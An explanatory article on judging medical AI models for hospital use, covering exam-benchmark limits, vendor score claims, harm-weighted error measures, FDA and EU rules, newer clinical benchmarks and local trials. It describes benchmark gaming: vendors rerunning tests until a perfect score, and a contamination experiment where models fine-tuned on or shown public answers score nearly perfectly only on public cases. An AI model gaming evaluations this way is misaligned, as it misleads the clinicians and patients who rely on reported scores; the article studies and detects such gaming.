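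The company reported that its model made 77% fewer errors than ChatGPT, which had scored 59%, so its own model scored about 90.6%. With 325 questions, sampling error is about 3 points either way, roughly as large as the model's lead over GPT-4. The company also claimed 31% fewer errors than Google's Med-PaLM 2, but acknowledged on its website that it could not compare the two directly because Google had reported results only on MedQA. The company criticised MedQA for offering four options where the sample exam usually has five, and for taking about half its questions from the first of the exam's three steps.

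Two years later, OpenEvidence (2025) announced a perfect score on the licensing exam. The press release links to an explanation of every answer but doesn't give the number of questions or attempts. In an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, Nadler agreed that an exam score is not the best way to judge the product for clinical use. The following month, Vishwanath and colleagues entered 500 MedQA questions into OpenEvidence's website, which answered 89.6% correctly. Both results can be true, because the questions differed and the company may have used another model for its exam run, but a doctor who knew only the headline would have expected far fewer mistakes.

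A perfect score is also less impressive if it took many attempts. Synthio Labs' *The Real Story Behind OpenEvidence's 100% on USMLE*, a blog post from another AI vendor, describes more than fifty runs to get a single perfect result. A model that answers each of 325 questions correctly 98.8% of the time, with independent errors, has a

$$0.988^{325} = 0.02$$

chance of getting them all right, or one run in 50. Dendritic Health claims 100% for its Neural Consult tool on 94, 109 and 122 questions from the three steps, the same numbers as in OpenEvidence's 2023 test. The company first made "minor formatting adjustments" to suit multiple-choice questions, so the tested version was not quite the public one.

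The University at Buffalo (2025) similarly cited a score of 95.2% on the third step when it presented its SCAI tool as a potential "critical partner for physicians". Stanford Medicine describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

### From the exam to a particular hospital

A model's average score depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model is right about 95% of heart and lung cases but only 70% of tropical infections. It would score 92.5% on an exam where nine questions in ten concern the heart or lungs and the rest concern tropical infections, but only 82.5% in a clinic where the two groups are equally common. Local treatment guidelines and drug shortages can lower the figure further, because an answer that suits a US exam may be wrong or impossible to follow elsewhere.

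The *BRIDGE* benchmark tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical data in nine languages. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday clinical documentation. An English score is an especially poor guide to performance in languages such as Zulu, where average exam accuracy was almost 29 points lower.

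A score may also stop applying when the developer updates the model. Warner and colleagues ranked models by a weighted win rate across the *Medmarks* benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had a lower win rate than GPT-5.1 on questions with checkable answers (62.4% against 64.0%) but a higher one on open-ended tasks (63.9% against 62.4%). Differences that small may be noise. Extra training in reasoning had a clearer effect, making the Ministral models worse on almost every dataset.

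Hospitals do not always know when such a change happens. While Wu and colleagues were testing clinical products by hand for NOHARM, one company told them it was updating its system and asked for a second test, and the team reported both results. A hospital without its own fixed test would not have noticed the difference.

A hospital that keeps patient data on its own computers may have to use a smaller model than the one whose score was reported. In the *Medmarks* tests, the average win rate was 64.5% for commercial models, 54.6% for large open-weight ones, 45.5% for small ones and 37.3% for the smallest group. Large models scored about 87% on questions about long patient records, while the smallest scored between 57% and 70%. Size is only a rough guide to performance, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beat the average of the next size group. The gap between small and large models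 was wider in the tests without answer options.

Hospitals often compress a model to fit their hardware by storing each weight with fewer bits. When Warner and colleagues compressed a Qwen model to 8 bits, its scores dropped by almost nothing. At 4 bits, it did slightly worse on most datasets. They tested only one model family, and scores could drop more for other models, so a hospital needs to test the compressed version it will run.

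### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Unlike accuracy, a measure of expected harm gives each error a weight according to its severity. If $n_s$ is the number of errors of severity $s$ in 1,000 cases and $w_s$ is the weight for that severity, expected harm per 1,000 cases is

$$H = \sum_s w_s n_s.$$

Wu and colleagues weight a mild error at 1, a moderate error at 8 and a severe error at 24. The table applies these weights to three invented models.

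| Model | Accuracy | Mild errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45 | 4 | 1 | 101 |
| B | 95% | 20 | 15 | 15 | 500 |
| C | 93% | 68 | 2 | 0 | 84 |

Models A and B make 50 errors each, but B causes about five times as much harm. C is less accurate than both but causes the least harm. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer A to B, and would reject C.

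The choice of weights matters, though. Wu and colleagues chose theirs because adjusting them changed the ranking of models little. They did not base them on measured injuries to patients. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the totals would be 57 for A, 110 for B and 72 for C. B is still the worst, but A now ranks as safer than C. A hospital could try several sets of weights that its own clinicians find reasonable and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

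These totals also count every error as if it reached the patient. If doctors caught 90% of B's severe errors and none of A's errors, B's total would fall to 176, still well above A's 101. Catching that many would be hard if most of the severe errors were omissions, as in NOHARM, because a missing blood test is harder to notice than a wrong dose on the screen.

A small test can miss the difference between A and B. B makes a severe error in 1.5% of cases, so the chance that 100 cases include none is $0.985^{100}$, or 22%. If a model makes no severe errors in $n$ independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so showing that severe errors occur less than once in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 cases without one.

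### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version dates from January 29, 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions come from the law, and software has to meet all of them to escape regulation as a device:

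1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

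None of these conditions is a performance threshold, so a MedQA score cannot satisfy any of them. A score is most relevant to the fourth. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, including the results of clinical validation studies. A developer could mention a benchmark score in that description, but a test on exam questions is not a clinical study.

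The use that MedQA most resembles, suggesting diagnoses to a doctor, is largely outside FDA review. Software can list possible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms and laboratory values without being a device. Software that gives only one diagnosis fails the third condition for this exclusion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

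Urgency affects whether the FDA enforces its rules, because a doctor in a hurry has less time to question the software. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems. The FDA does not plan to enforce its rules against this program, but it still reviews a version that predicts problems in the next 24 hours, as well as software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis.

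The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. The FDA states that its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers, which would include a symptom checker that meets the definition of a device. A general chatbot is harder to classify because its status depends on its developer's intended use. If the developer does not offer it for medical use, it may fall outside the device rules even when doctors use it to choose treatments. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, points out that marketing can therefore affect a product's legal position.

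On January 7, 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still lists an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance among the policies the agency intends to follow.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no similar exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Software that its maker intends to inform diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it. The maker also needs a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring the product after launch. Software belongs to class III, the strictest class, if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just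 because a hospital uses it, so an ordinary chatbot can go unreviewed in Europe too.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI medical devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk. It adds duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight, and requires makers to state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. A benchmark score could be one of those measures, but it could not replace the clinical evaluation. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so a hospital needs to check which duties already apply to a product.

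### Tests closer to clinical work

Three newer tests cover more of what clinicians do than MedQA does. The table shows the latest available results for each, but two come from a vendor's own announcement.

| Test | Who built it | What it contains | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | 525 conversations between clinicians and a model | 85.0% for Medscape's Clarus, reported by Medscape |
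| NOHARM | ARISE, a Stanford–Harvard research network | 100 specialist consultations and 1,000 variants | 88.6% for Clarus on version 2, reported by Medscape |
| *Medmarks* | Sophont, MedARC and Prime Intellect | 30 public benchmarks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on checkable answers, GPT-5.2 first on open-ended tasks |

For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI selected 525 of 15,079 conversations by physicians, according to *MDIA* (2026). The physicians came from 50 countries and 26 specialties. They asked for help with patients, documents and medical research, and some deliberately tried to make the model fail. The system being tested writes the next reply, and a grader checks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that case. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the official score adjusts for length because long replies can influence automated graders.

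On November 29, 2026, Medscape announced a score of 85.0% for Clarus, compared with 69.2% for the best published competitor. However, the company tested its "underlying AI models", and the product that doctors use may behave differently. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models provides the benchmark. Because OpenAI selected the cases, the score does not measure how often a system gives a poor answer in ordinary use.

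NOHARM measures harm directly, but its 1,100 tasks provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ten variants of one case tend to produce the same errors as the original, and Wu and colleagues report correlations within a case of 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case and a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

$$\frac{1100}{1 + (11-1)\rho},$$

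or between about 116 and 183. All the cases also came from outpatient consultations at one academic centre, and they may not represent hospital wards or simple primary care.

The severe-error rates also need a baseline. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, more than following any model in the main comparison. A hospital's usual alternative to a model is its current care, so it needs to know how often its own doctors make the same errors. In the NOHARM study, 101 physicians wrote better plans with a model's help than without, although they left out many of its useful suggestions.

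Wu and colleagues used language models to grade the answers. These graders often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it, which may exaggerate the number of omissions. The graders still agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect). However, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites another study in which different models showed almost no agreement when they gave answers an overall score. Model judges may be more reliable when they only check for a particular action.

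Companies already advertise their results on these tests. AMBOSS promotes its LiSA tool as the most accurate and complete clinical AI in NOHARM. But the differences in severe-error rates between the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, so a hospital worried mainly about severe harm can't use those rates to justify choosing LiSA over the others. If the 88.6% that Medscape reports is NOHARM's main score, it combines precision and recall and does not mean that 88.6% of the answers were safe.

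*Medmarks* is useful for comparing many models under the same conditions, since anyone can download and run it. It includes MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, as well as medical calculations, corrections to clinical notes and simulated consultations. The ranking depends heavily on the type of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on tasks with checkable answers but eighth of twelve on open-ended tasks. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tasks are still single questions and that the suite contains little on safety or fairness. A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison, so it can change when new ones are added.

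### Private questions and local trials

Because of the risk of contamination, Wu and colleagues released only 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept the rest private. To see whether they could detect cheating, they fine-tuned one model on the public cases and gave another the public answers in its prompt. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the other models in the study showed that pattern.

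Outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes or bias. The questions can also leak during testing, since a vendor's computers receive every one. For this reason, Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical tools not to keep the study's data. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but a new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Keeping some private questions from one edition to the next would help separate a change in the model from a change in the test.

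A silent trial tests the model on the hospital's own patients, whom even a private benchmark does not include. The model runs on their current records, but clinicians do not see its answers. Reviewers later compare those answers with what the clinicians did and what happened to the patients. This exposes problems missing from prepared cases, such as absent test results or copied notes, without putting patients at risk from the model's advice.

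A silent trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the model. Stanford Medicine describes studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even when they could have spotted the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without the advice. Clinicians' decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging the model, because reviewers who counted every disagreement as a model error would penalise it whenever it was right and the clinician was wrong.

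Monitoring has to continue after launch because the model, the patients and the staff's habits can all change. But a small audit detects rare errors slowly. Suppose reviewers check 200 answers a month and normally expect two, or 1%, to contain a severe error. If they investigate whenever they find five or more, they will have a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the true rate doubles to 2%, they will have only about a 37% chance of noticing in any given month, so detection will take nearly three months on average. Checking high-risk answers more often and making it easy for staff to report errors would help find problems sooner.

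### What a hospital could ask for

A hospital could ask for evidence in stages and stop when a product fails one of them:

1. **A defined use.** The vendor states who will use the product, for which decisions, and whether regulators treat it as a medical device.
2. **A reproducible benchmark result.** The vendor names the exact model version, the questions, the prompt and the number of attempts. Someone else repeats the test on the version that the hospital will run, including any compression.
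3. **An independent test of open-ended advice.** It counts omissions as well as wrong recommendations, and reports severe errors separately from the average.
4. **A test on past local records.** The sample includes the hospital's own languages and common conditions, and clinicians who do not know which system wrote an answer rate its potential for harm.
5. **A silent trial.** The hospital decides beforehand how many severe errors it will accept and collects enough cases to measure the rate.
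6. **A limited launch with a comparison group.** The hospital compares the care and health of patients whose clinicians have the tool with those whose clinicians do not. Randomly assigning clinicians, as Penda Health did in Nairobi, makes the comparison more reliable.
7. **Continued monitoring.** The hospital repeats its local tests after every update and agrees in advance what would make it switch the product off.

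A zero-shot score belongs in the second stage. It is easy to obtain, and the hospital can use it to rule out models that lack basic medical knowledge before clinicians spend time reviewing their answers. To choose between leading models with similar scores, the hospital needs the later stages. It can also rerun the same questions after an update, when a sudden fall in the score would be a reason to delay the new version until someone has found the cause.
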